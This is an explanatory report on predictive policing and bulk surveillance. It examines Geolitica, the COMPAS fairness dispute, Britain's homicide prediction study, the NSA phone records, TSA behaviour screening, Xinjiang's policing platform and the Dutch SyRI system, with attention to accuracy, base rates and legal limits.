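The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ended. It had made no plan to pay for the models itself and had never obtained the algorithm from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, said the police should never have used the models, given years of public criticism and a study showing they were ineffective.

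### Predicting places instead of people

Some police forces have tried to avoid the problems of scoring individuals by predicting where crimes will happen. Geolitica, a company called PredPol until 2021, sold software that used past crime reports to predict crimes at particular locations each day. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there between February and December 2018. Each prediction gave a type of crime, a place and a police shift lasting just over 11 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5%, were correct. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

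A patrol could make a good prediction look wrong by scaring off the criminal. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) therefore left out places that officers had visited. This made little difference, because officers had visited only 129 of the predicted locations, and Plainfield officials said even those visits were coincidences.

The count is somewhat unfair to Geolitica. Victims report fewer than half of crimes, and a crime on one particular block during one particular shift is so unlikely that even a helpful forecast would usually be wrong. The software is useful to a patrol if it picks better places than officers would, which The Markup did not test. Field experiments have had mixed results. Saunders and colleagues describe one study, co-written by developers of such software, in which the software's predictions were better than crime analysts'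 and reduced crime, and another in which predictive policing did not reduce property crime.

But Plainfield's software also made far too many predictions, about 80 a day for a handful of crime types, in a city that never recorded more than 22 crimes of all types in one day. Plainfield's police hardly used it and eventually dropped it. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023.

### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

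Even a score that predicts fairly well can be unfair to some groups. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, the defendant-scoring tool whose accuracy Pollanen measured. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

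Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a judge looking at a high score needs to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. By that standard, the tool treated the two groups about equally. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk went on to reoffend.

ProPublica's and Northpointe's numbers were both right, but ProPublica compared error rates and Northpointe compared precision. A score usually cannot make both equal across groups. An invented example with two groups of 1,000 people shows why.

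| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Harmless people flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

In both groups, 60% of flagged people reoffend, and the score flags the same share of reoffenders. But a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. If the designers cut group A's false positive rate to 10% to match group B's, the score would flag only 50 harmless people in group A. To keep precision at 60%, it could then flag only 75 of that group's 500 reoffenders, so its sensitivity there would fall to 15%.

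The general result comes from rearranging the formula for precision. With *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate, as before:

$$f = s \times \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

If a score has the same sensitivity and precision for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ, unless it never flags a harmless person or never catches a real threat. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result in 2016. In Pollanen's hypothetical case, by contrast, the two groups were equally dangerous and the tool wrongly treated one as riskier. Better risk factors could fix that tool, but redesigning an imperfect score cannot make all three measures equal across groups with different base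 rates.

The conflict remains when threats are rare. If one group contains four times as many plotters per head as another, a system with equal precision and sensitivity for both groups will flag the first group's harmless members about four times as often as the other's. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and the people who choose the threshold are rarely among those wrongly flagged.

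### The argument from discrimination

Critics of predictive policing also doubt that the recorded base rates are accurate. A score based on arrests overstates the risk for people in heavily policed areas. Acting on it brings more patrols and arrests there, which seem to confirm the score. Comparing the predictions with later arrests would not reveal the mistake, because both depend on where police patrol.

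A serious objection to systems like Chicago's is that they can reproduce racial disparities in arrests. The Inspector General's office noted that the racial make-up of the people with scores matched that of the people the city arrested, and 77% of those on the original list were Black. In 2021, The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo found that Geolitica's predictions fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 American cities. Geolitica used crime reports instead of arrests, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, since American surveys have found that Black, Latino and poorer victims are more likely to report a crime.

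But not all of the recorded differences come from policing. Homicides are hard to overlook, and Home Office figures show that Black people in England and Wales were 4.7 times as likely as white people to be homicide victims in the year to March 2018. A score that ignored such differences could miss the people in most danger. That is a good reason to offer them protection, but most people on Chicago's original list got more police attention instead.

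### The case for scoring

The main argument for scores is that the alternative is usually an officer's own judgement, which can be prejudiced too. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) cites research from over 30 countries suggesting that structured tools predict violent reoffending better than clinical judgement alone. A formula also gives the same answer for the same facts, whoever is on duty. And outsiders can test a formula for bias, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, much more easily than they can test an officer's judgement.

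This is a strong argument for using scores in probation and sentencing, where officials have to assess someone's risk anyway. It is weaker for a list like Chicago's, which can draw police attention to people who have not been convicted of anything. Some defenders answer that police have to focus their limited time on somebody, and that a judge will review the case before any punishment. But as Saunders and colleagues noted, courts had not reviewed the use of predictions to single people out for extra police scrutiny, which can be a burden even if it never leads to a charge.

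Risk analysis can also be used to direct help, and false positives matter much less when the result is an offer of counselling or a street light. The sheriff's office in Chicago used the scores for a voluntary programme that taught people in custody to manage anger and resolve conflicts. In Newark, New Jersey, analysts found that many aggravated assaults happened on vacant lots. A housing organisation used the findings to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

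Chicago's pilot did not really test this idea, because the only district that offered help had fewer than 5% of the people on the list. The evaluation is good evidence that giving police a list of names without a plan does not prevent shootings. We still don't know whether social workers would have saved lives with the same list.

### Britain's homicide prediction project

The UK's Ministry of Justice has tried something similar with people who already have convictions. Its Homicide Prediction Project became widely known in April 2025, after the civil liberties group Statewatch obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests. According to Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*, Greater Manchester Police had shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. The data included information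 about mental health, addiction and self-harm. Statewatch argued that the system would build police racism into its predictions, and noted that the documents included the phrase "future operationalisation".

The ministry described a more limited project in its response to a *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023). It said the project was for research only, used police data only on people with a conviction and a full risk assessment, and would produce results that did not affect how the justice system treated anyone. The disagreement may be partly about labels, because someone with a conviction can also appear in police files as a victim or witness.

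The ministry published the results in December 2025 as the study by Setchi and colleagues. It covered 274,811 people who had convictions before 2015, about 4.2% of whom were convicted of homicide or other serious non-sexual violence over the next nine years. The final models used 40 pieces of information, chosen from over 1,500. Of the people the models flagged, about one in five men and about one in 15 women were convicted of such an offence.

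Those results are about four times better than chance, but they come from favourable conditions. Everyone in the study had a criminal record, the researchers counted many crimes besides homicide, and each person had nine years to commit one. The published accuracy and precision imply that the model for men flagged only about one in six of those who went on to commit serious violence. It classified 93.5% of men correctly, while flagging nobody would have classified 95.5% correctly.

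Some of the most intrusive data was of little use. No health variable was among the 100 most useful for men, although documents that Statewatch obtained show that the ministry expected health information to have "significant predictive power". The researchers warned that the data might be too poor to settle the question. Adding local police records did not improve the predictions either, but those records covered only about 8% of the people in the study. Violence in prison was much more informative. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later.

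Setchi and colleagues tested the model for racial bias and found no significant difference in false positive rates between ethnic groups after adjusting for differences in their base rates and characteristics. But differences in base rates can themselves make harmless people in one group more likely to be flagged, as the COMPAS dispute showed. The adjusted figures therefore do not show how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group.

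The project remains a research study. The ministry has not announced an operational version, but it already scores people on their risk of reoffending. Statewatch's *UK over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* describes the current tool, which the government planned to replace in 2026. Setchi and colleagues recommended that future scores take account of behaviour in prison. The ministry also plans to use machine learning to identify children at risk of offending so that schools and social workers can step in early, according to Key4biz's *UK, l'AI per prevedere e prevenire la criminalità minorile*.

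The EU has banned some kinds of crime prediction, but in Britain senior police want more of it. Andy Marsh heads the College of Policing, which sets police standards in England and Wales. In January 2026 he proposed using prediction to find the 1,000 men most dangerous to women and girls, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*. Marsh previously ran Avon and Somerset Police, which built at least 23 predictive models. Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* reports that Bristol's council stopped using two of the models, meant to identify children at risk of exploitation, after staff lost confidence in the scores. When reviewers tried to test those two models, they could not find the source code.

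The force's model for predicting offenders does better. About three quarters of the people it flags do offend, but it misses about two thirds of those who will. The government has promised a national registry of police AI that will record how forces checked each tool before using it, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*. The registry could prevent a repeat of the missing code in Bristol, but Chicago's experience suggests that forces should also have to test how officers use the scores.

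## US searches for terrorists in bulk data after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies searched the records or behaviour of huge numbers of ordinary people for the few who might be planning mass murder. These searches were closer to what preventing catastrophic misuse would require than the models in Chicago and Britain, which ranked people the police already knew and predicted crimes that happen every week.

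Agencies can search bulk data by pattern or by link. In a pattern search, analysts describe what terrorist planning tends to look like, and software finds everyone whose records match. In a link search, investigators start with a known suspect and trace that person's calls, addresses and payments to other people.

### Total Information Awareness

The most ambitious pattern search, Total Information Awareness, never got beyond research. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started it in 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser. He reasoned that terrorists have to travel, rent rooms, buy things and talk to each other, all of which leaves records. Experts playing terrorists would plan imaginary attacks to work out what records each kind of attack should leave. Software would then look for the same combinations in real data, which might include travel,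 banking, medical and housing records. DARPA planned to link existing databases so that analysts could search them as one.

Poindexter also funded research on protecting privacy, such as software that would hide people's names until an analyst had permission to see them. The programme's documents mention training algorithms to recognise patterns, but Jonas and Harper found the documents unclear about how much the programme would rely on data mining.

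Civil liberties groups and conservative commentators objected that the government would compile a file on every American. Poindexter was poorly placed to reassure them because a jury had convicted him of lying to Congress over the Iran-Contra affair, although an appeals court had overturned the verdict. In early 2003, Congress restricted the programme's use on Americans and demanded a report. DARPA renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. That summer, senators publicised another project from Poindexter's office, a market where traders could have bet on events such as assassinations, and he resigned. Congress closed the office and cut off the programme's funding in September.

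The programme therefore ended before anyone found out whether it could work. But Jonas and Harper cite a 2006 press report that research on predicting attacks from personal records had moved to a group linked to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for US intelligence. In May 2004, federal auditors counted 14 other data-mining programmes, planned or running, for analysing intelligence and detecting terrorists, ten of which used personal information.

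### Patterns and links

Jonas, a data scientist at IBM, and Harper, a privacy specialist at the Cato Institute, argued that pattern searches could not find terrorists because there were too few past attacks to learn from. They compared the problem with marketing, where retailers have millions of past purchases to study. Even so, the average response rates that Jonas and Harper cite for direct marketing ranged from 0.04% for television to 5.78% for telephone calls. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a person can fit a customer profile perfectly and still not want to buy anything, but it shows that plentiful data does not guarantee precise predictions about individuals.

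They also described a pattern search that Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, tried soon after the attacks. He adapted his marketing software to look for people with characteristics that he thought suggested terrorist ties, including ethnicity and religion. He eventually listed the 1,200 people he considered most threatening, and five of them were among the 19 hijackers. That is over 60,000 times better than picking US residents at random, but only one name in 240 was a hijacker's, and the list missed the other 14. Asher also made the list when he already knew who had carried out the attacks and how, so it is poor evidence that he could have found them beforehand.

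Link searches might have done better. US intelligence knew by January 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two future hijackers, had attended a terrorist planning meeting in Malaysia. In March the CIA learned that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not tell the FBI. Officials did not put the two men on a watchlist until 24 August 2001. The FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case.

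Both men lived openly. Al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego phone book, and both had driving licences in their real names. Their records also linked them to other plotters. Al-Hazmi had used the same address as two other hijackers and the same credit card as a third. Another hijacker had booked his ticket with the frequent-flyer number of Mohamed Atta, the ringleader. Jonas and Harper concluded that agencies needed to follow the leads they had, and that new technology for prediction would have distracted them.

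This account also benefits from hindsight, as Jonas and Harper partly admit, because investigators in 2001 had many other leads that went nowhere. A link search also needs a suspect to start from and accomplices to find. Jonas and Harper therefore give a good reason to prefer link searches against organised groups such as al-Qaeda, but not a way to find a lone attacker.

The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in its 2008 report on privacy and counterterrorism. It judged that identifying terrorists automatically, through data mining or any other known method, was neither feasible nor desirable. It was more hopeful about software that helps analysts pursue people they already have reason to suspect. It also wanted agencies to show that a programme works before using it widely, submit it to independent oversight and compensate people it harms by mistake.

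American agencies have kept investing in the technology. *Data, AI, and the Future of U.S. Counterterrorism* describes petabytes of terrorism-related data that the government has collected over 20 years and a push since 2018 to apply machine learning across national security. Better software could make it much cheaper to recheck each flagged person's records.

### The NSA's phone records

The NSA's bulk phone-records programme was a link search that required records about nearly everyone. The agency began collecting them in 2001, and from 2006 did so under secret court orders based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The public learned the details in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

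Phone companies had to send the NSA new records every day. As Landau and Lubin (2020) describe, the order to Verizon covered the numbers at both ends of a call, identifiers for the phone and its SIM card, and the time and length of the call. The records did not include what anyone said.

To search them, an analyst needed a starting number that the NSA reasonably suspected of links to a terrorist group. Software listed the numbers that had been in contact with it, then the contacts of those numbers, and then their contacts. If every number had 100 contacts that no other number shared, these three steps, or "hops", would reach just over a million numbers. Real contacts overlap, which lowers the total, but a number that many people call, such as a takeaway restaurant's, could add thousands of people with no other connection to the starting number.

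The NSA always denied searching the whole collection for patterns, and no evidence has emerged that it did. But it broke the rule about starting numbers for more than two years. In early 2009, the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the required standard of suspicion.

### What the phone records achieved

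The best public assessment of the programme is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan federal agency whose five members had access to classified documents and briefings. According to the findings quoted in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*, the board could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It also knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped discover an unknown plot. The board did not find that officials had acted in bad faith.

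Officials had said that NSA surveillance contributed to 54 counterterrorism successes around the world, but most involved a separate programme that collected the content of foreigners' communications. The strongest example involving the phone records was Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego. The NSA noticed that his number was indirectly linked to an extremist in Somalia, and a jury later convicted him of sending money to the militant group al-Shabaab. The board counted this as the only case in which the phone records programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect. Moalin was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him without the programme. emptywheel's *Are Even the Basaaly Moalin Claims Falling Apart Now* (2014) suggested that an investigation of the money-transfer agent prosecuted with him could have led the FBI to him. In 2020 a federal appeals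 court ruled that the bulk collection had been illegal but upheld Moalin's conviction. It also said that the classified record did not support officials' public statements about how much the programme had contributed to his case.

Another example was the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The phone records gave the FBI a new number for one of the plotters, but agents already knew about him. Officials also argued that the programme would have revealed that al-Mihdhar was in San Diego before the 2001 attacks, because he had phoned a known al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. The board replied that the government already had the Yemen number and could have asked for its records without collecting everybody else's.

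Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with the recommendation to end the programme. Cook thought the majority put too much weight on whether the programme had stopped a particular attack. The records could also help investigators to decide which leads mattered and to confirm other intelligence, and could provide "peace of mind" by showing that a foreign plot had no American contacts. Brand stressed that the programme might prove valuable in a future crisis even if it had not yet done so.

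Brand's point is fair when attacks are rare. A programme that prevented a major attack once every seven years on average would have a 37% chance of preventing none in any given seven years. But defenders of almost any surveillance programme could make the same argument. It is more useful to ask how much bulk collection adds beyond what investigators could learn by asking phone companies about particular suspects. Neither the Moalin case nor the subway plot shows that it added much.

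Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. Under the replacement system, phone companies kept the records and the NSA could request those within two hops of an approved number. The NSA shut the system down in 2019 after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to. The system had cost about $100 million over four years, and only two of its intelligence reports contained information the FBI did not already have.

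### Looking for nervous passengers

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, tried to find terrorists by watching how passengers behaved. Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined this programme, called SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), in *Aviation Security* (2013). By 2012 SPOT had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports, and it had cost about $900 million since 2007.

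The officers learned to recognise 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and the like. They watched each passenger in the security queue, typically for less than 30 seconds, and gave points for the signs they saw. Anyone who scored above a threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and some casual questions, which took 13 minutes on average. The officers called the police if they then found something like a forged document or if the passenger gained enough further points.

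At 49 airports over two years, officers selected about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and referred about 8,700 of them to police, who arrested 365. The database's categories for these arrests included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency, but not terrorism. TSA officials said that other agencies had received 50 to 60 cases to check for possible terrorist ties, but the TSA rarely learned the results.

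These figures do not prove that SPOT failed, because perhaps none of the about 1.3 billion passengers who went through the 176 airports in those two years was about to attack a plane. A 13-minute check is also short enough to make many false alarms tolerable. SPOT should be judged by whether its officers chose passengers better than chance. If they did not, the TSA could have searched passengers at random and saved most of the money.

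GAO looked at four reviews covering more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the reviews found that police and other trained observers did no better than anyone else. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret some signs differently. Some officers selected up to 26 passengers per 160 hours of work, while at least 76 had no part in selecting anyone in two years.

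The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, had commissioned a study comparing SPOT with random selection. It found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the definition. But the officers searching the passengers knew which ones SPOT had selected, and may have searched them more thoroughly. SPOT passengers also began the screening with points already against them, while randomly selected passengers had few or none, so the same later behaviour was more likely to get a SPOT passenger referred to police. At one airport, officers called out whatever numbers came to mind instead of following the random selection procedure.

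The department accused GAO of using different statistical methods and reaching misleading conclusions. GAO answered that it had repeated the original analysis before extending it, and that both versions linked some of the signs to high-risk passengers. It objected that the data was too unreliable to support either a positive or a negative conclusion. SPOT had by then been in development or use for ten years, and GAO recommended limiting its funding until the TSA had better evidence.

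### Does the Constitution allow it?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. But under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held that police did not need a warrant to learn which numbers a robbery suspect had dialled, because he had given those numbers to the phone company.

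The government relied on *Smith* to defend the NSA's programme. The programme's critics replied that recording one suspect's calls for a few days is very different from keeping years of records about a whole country. Two federal judges disagreed over this in December 2013, and the Supreme Court never decided the question.

The Court has since limited the doctrine for location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained a week or more of a robbery suspect's phone locations from his wireless carriers without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search. It reasoned that people can hardly avoid carrying phones, and that location records reveal far more about their lives than a list of phone numbers does.

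The latest ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerned a search that began without a suspect. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to provide anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank during one hour. Google found 19 users. Police examined two hours of movements for nine of them, then asked for the names of three, including the robber, Okello Chatrie.

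On 29 June 2026, the Court rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location tracking. It reasoned that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that police can pick whichever hours they like from a database that covers everyone. It also noted that Google repeatedly urged people to turn the tracking on without explaining how detailed it was. The vote was 6–3, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), with Justice Samuel Alito writing in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data.

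The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, so *Chatrie* does not ban geofence searches. But it makes preventive searches of this kind harder to justify. Police in Virginia could cite a crime, a place and a time in their application, while an agency looking for future attackers might have none of these. The Court also compared location history to emails and calendars, and that reasoning could protect other private material on company servers, such as chatbot conversations.

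But the Court did not overrule *Smith* or the bank-records case, so the government still has a good argument that it can collect dialled numbers and many purchase records without a warrant. Congress can forbid such collection, as it did with bulk phone records in 2015. The Fourth Amendment also leaves some room for emergencies. In a 2000 case about drug checkpoints, the Supreme Court said police could almost certainly set up a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack.

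### Did people change what they read?

Mass surveillance can harm people the government never investigates by making them avoid lawful activities in case someone is watching. The Snowden disclosures gave researchers an unusual chance to measure this chilling effect, because millions of people learned about the surveillance at the same time.

*Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jon Penney, compared trends in monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after June 2013. Penney chose the articles using a list of words that the Department of Homeland Security looked for on social media. His data ran from January 2012 to August 2014. Traffic to the articles fell by roughly 20% after June 2013, and monthly views, which had been rising, began to decline. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same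 change.

The timing fits a chilling effect, but other events could have contributed to the fall in page views. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably led more people to read articles about terrorism shortly before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look bigger. Penney also had only total page views, so he could not tell who had stopped reading or whether they had found the same information elsewhere.

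Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. People rated each term's sensitivity separately. After the disclosures, searches for the more sensitive terms fell compared with less sensitive ones.

The study's main strength is that it compared sensitive terms with ordinary ones, because a general drop in Google use would have affected both. But Google publishes only relative search volumes, so the study could not show how many people changed their behaviour.

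Surveys record people's own accounts of how surveillance affected them, but they are weaker evidence. In late 2013, the writers' organisation PEN American Center surveyed about 520 American writers. Of these, 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance, and 28% said they had cut back on or avoided social media. Writers worried about surveillance may have been more likely to respond, and writers may worry about it more than other people do.

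All three studies measured how people reacted to news about surveillance, so they cannot show how long the effect lasts once people get used to being watched. Keeping a programme secret would avoid the effect until somebody leaked it, but would also prevent it from deterring attackers.

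## Population-wide risk scoring in Xinjiang and the Netherlands

American courts, auditors and legislators could examine the searches that followed the 2001 attacks, and eventually ended or restricted several of them. China has run a far more intrusive system in Xinjiang, a region in its far west, where no independent court can examine or restrict it. The Dutch government ran a much milder system to look for benefit fraud, until a court struck down the law behind it in 2020.

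### Xinjiang's predictive policing platform

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. In 2009, Uyghur rioters in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. The government responded with a "Strike Hard Campaign" against terrorism and has held up to a million people in "political education" camps without trial. Officials chose many of the detainees with the help of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. This system, supplied by a state-owned military contractor, collects data about everyone in the region and flags people for investigation.

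Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The group obtained a copy of the app that officers used to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. The researchers had no password and could not connect to the central system, so they could see what officers had to record and investigate but not how the platform combined the data. Much of the platform appeared to run on simple rules. For example, if the person buying petrol for a car was not its registered owner, the platform prompted an officer to find out why.

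The platform tracked phones, ID cards and vehicles as people passed cameras and checkpoints. It also monitored electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officers who visited people's homes added details such as height, blood type, political affiliation, bank accounts and the names of relatives.

The app listed 36 "person types" for officers to look out for. A few had some connection with violence, such as people who knew how to weld and make explosives, or relatives of suicide bombers. But the list also included people who seldom used their front door, had stopped using a smartphone, or had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". The app treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and officers had to investigate people simply because a relative had a new phone number.

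Some of these could be reasonable clues in an investigation that already had a suspect. A bomb-maker might use a lot of electricity, for example. The form for unusual electricity use included questions about cutting tools, as well as innocent reasons such as farming or renovation. But in a region of millions, almost everyone who uses more electricity than usual has an innocent reason, and officers could use the form to mark people as suspicious if they had "no explanation".

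Officials also graded people as high, medium or low risk, often with a score out of 100. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that officials deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or just being Uyghur. These scores counted ethnicity directly, whereas Chicago's reproduced racial disparities through arrest records.

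### What happened to people who were flagged

The platform sent the officer an "investigative mission" by phone. The officer questioned the person or their relatives, often searched their phone for banned software, and recorded whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, officers could receive instructions through the app to collect information about someone, hold them for questioning or arrest them at once.

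The platform also restricted people's movements without telling them why. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in a police detention centre. A week after his release, he walked into a shopping centre and set off an alarm. He told the police that they had released him because he was innocent. They advised him to avoid public places and agreed that he might as well stay at home.

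Leaked government briefings suggest that the officer's visit cleared almost nobody, although a second check of this kind can make a poor detector useful. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested 706, according to ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that they put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not yet deal with 5,508 others. That leaves about 400 people, under 2%, whom officials might have cleared.

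A later leak gives the reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture in Xinjiang, dated around late 2018. The list came from an anonymous source, but Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it. The list gives terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but contains no allegation that any of those people committed, supported or planned violence. About four in five of them were detained because of something a relative had done. One woman on the list had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's.

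The list covers only detainees, so it can't show how often officials chose not to detain someone the platform had flagged. It is still strong evidence that a flag could lead to the detention of someone who had shown no sign of violence.

The same investigation quotes a Xinjiang official who helped carry out the platform's orders. The official said police at first arrested people for things like spreading terrorist videos or funding a militant group. Then local authorities received arrest quotas, and "we began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Later, exhausted officials stopped checking properly. They would ask a villager whether he had been working in his fields and, if he said yes, record that everything was fine. A real plotter could have passed this check by giving the same answer. This is one person's account, but it describes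 a system that was cruel to innocent people and bad at catching terrorists.

### The Chinese government's defence

The Chinese government called the leaked briefings fabrications. Its embassy in London said that there were no detention camps, only vocational training centres for preventing terrorism, and that trainees kept their personal freedom. It said that terrorists had carried out thousands of attacks in Xinjiang between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the three years after the new measures began. The Xinjiang government told Kang that it respects privacy, does not target any ethnic group and uses surveillance to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity". It also pointed out that Western countries use such technology.

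Some of the attacks were certainly real, and any government would have had to try to prevent more. But the denial about the camps is not credible, because ICIJ also obtained the manual for running them, which requires staff to double-lock dormitory doors and prevent escapes. Independent observers cannot check the claim about attacks, because the government controls information about violence in the region.

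Even if the claim is true, it would not show that the platform could identify terrorists, because mass detention could greatly reduce attacks even if people were chosen at random. A government that randomly detained a million of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims would catch about one in 13 plotters and would probably frighten many of the others into giving up.

### Mission creep

Officials in Xinjiang expanded the system by detaining more kinds of people, as the arrest quotas show, and by finding new uses for the data. By 2018 and 2019, they were using the platform to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to pick out model members of the Communist Party. In one county they used it to choose politically reliable people for a scheme that sent Uyghurs to work in distant factories, often under coercion. They also linked it to records of second-hand car sales. The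 contractor that built the platform later won a nearly $43 million contract to build one in Yinchuan, the capital of another region with a large Muslim minority.

The usual argument about mission creep is that collecting the data is expensive and controversial, but each new use costs little, and there is always another problem the data might help to solve. A defender of monitoring can answer that Xinjiang's government wanted to control a whole population from the start, so the technology only helped it do what it already intended. Human Rights Watch itself concluded that countering genuine terrorism did not seem to be a central goal of the platform. A democracy could write a narrow purpose into law and let courts enforce it, which is roughly what the Dutch government said it had done.

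### How SyRI searched for benefit fraud

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (risk indication system), linked government databases to find people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes or breaking labour laws. Dutch agencies had experimented with such methods for years. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, they compared water companies' records with benefit claims in 65 municipalities to check people's living arrangements. This resembled the monitoring of electricity meters in Xinjiang, but the Dutch checks did not lead to detention in camps.

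A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax office, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run a search. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes what happened next:

1. A foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency combined the bodies' records and replaced names, addresses and identity numbers with codes.
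2. Software compared the records with a list of risk indicators and gave points for each one that applied. An example was someone on benefits who had several lock-up garages and had registered several vehicles in a short time.
3. If the points reached a fixed cut-off, the agency decoded the person's identity and sent the data to analysts at the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate.
4. The analysts decided which cases deserved investigation, and the minister sent a "risk report" on each of these people to the bodies that had asked for the search.

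The bodies could then review the person's file, visit their home to check the claim or hold a hearing to prepare sanctions, according to Leiden University (2020). They could not impose a penalty based on the risk report alone. If the analysts decided against a report, they had to destroy the person's data within four weeks.

These safeguards were much better than Xinjiang's. The search had stages, people reviewed the results, and names stayed hidden until the software flagged someone. But the points system may have been flawed, because an indicator earned more points partly for being rare, and a rare characteristic is a useful clue only if it is more common among cheats than among honest claimants. The government said that its indicators had been proven in practice, but it did not show the court how.

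### The "fair balance" test

Several civil liberties groups and a trade union federation challenged the law behind SyRI under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A government may interfere with this right only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as national security, preventing crime or the country's economic wellbeing. Judges therefore ask whether the purpose is important enough, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the law strikes a "fair balance" between the public benefit and the loss of privacy.

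On 5 February 2020, the court accepted that fighting fraud was important enough. The government had estimated welfare fraud alone at between half a billion and a billion euros. The groups argued that SyRI's projects had not found much fraud, but the court replied that the government did not have to prove beforehand that the system worked. This was generous to the government, because a system that finds no fraud has no benefit to weigh against the loss of privacy.

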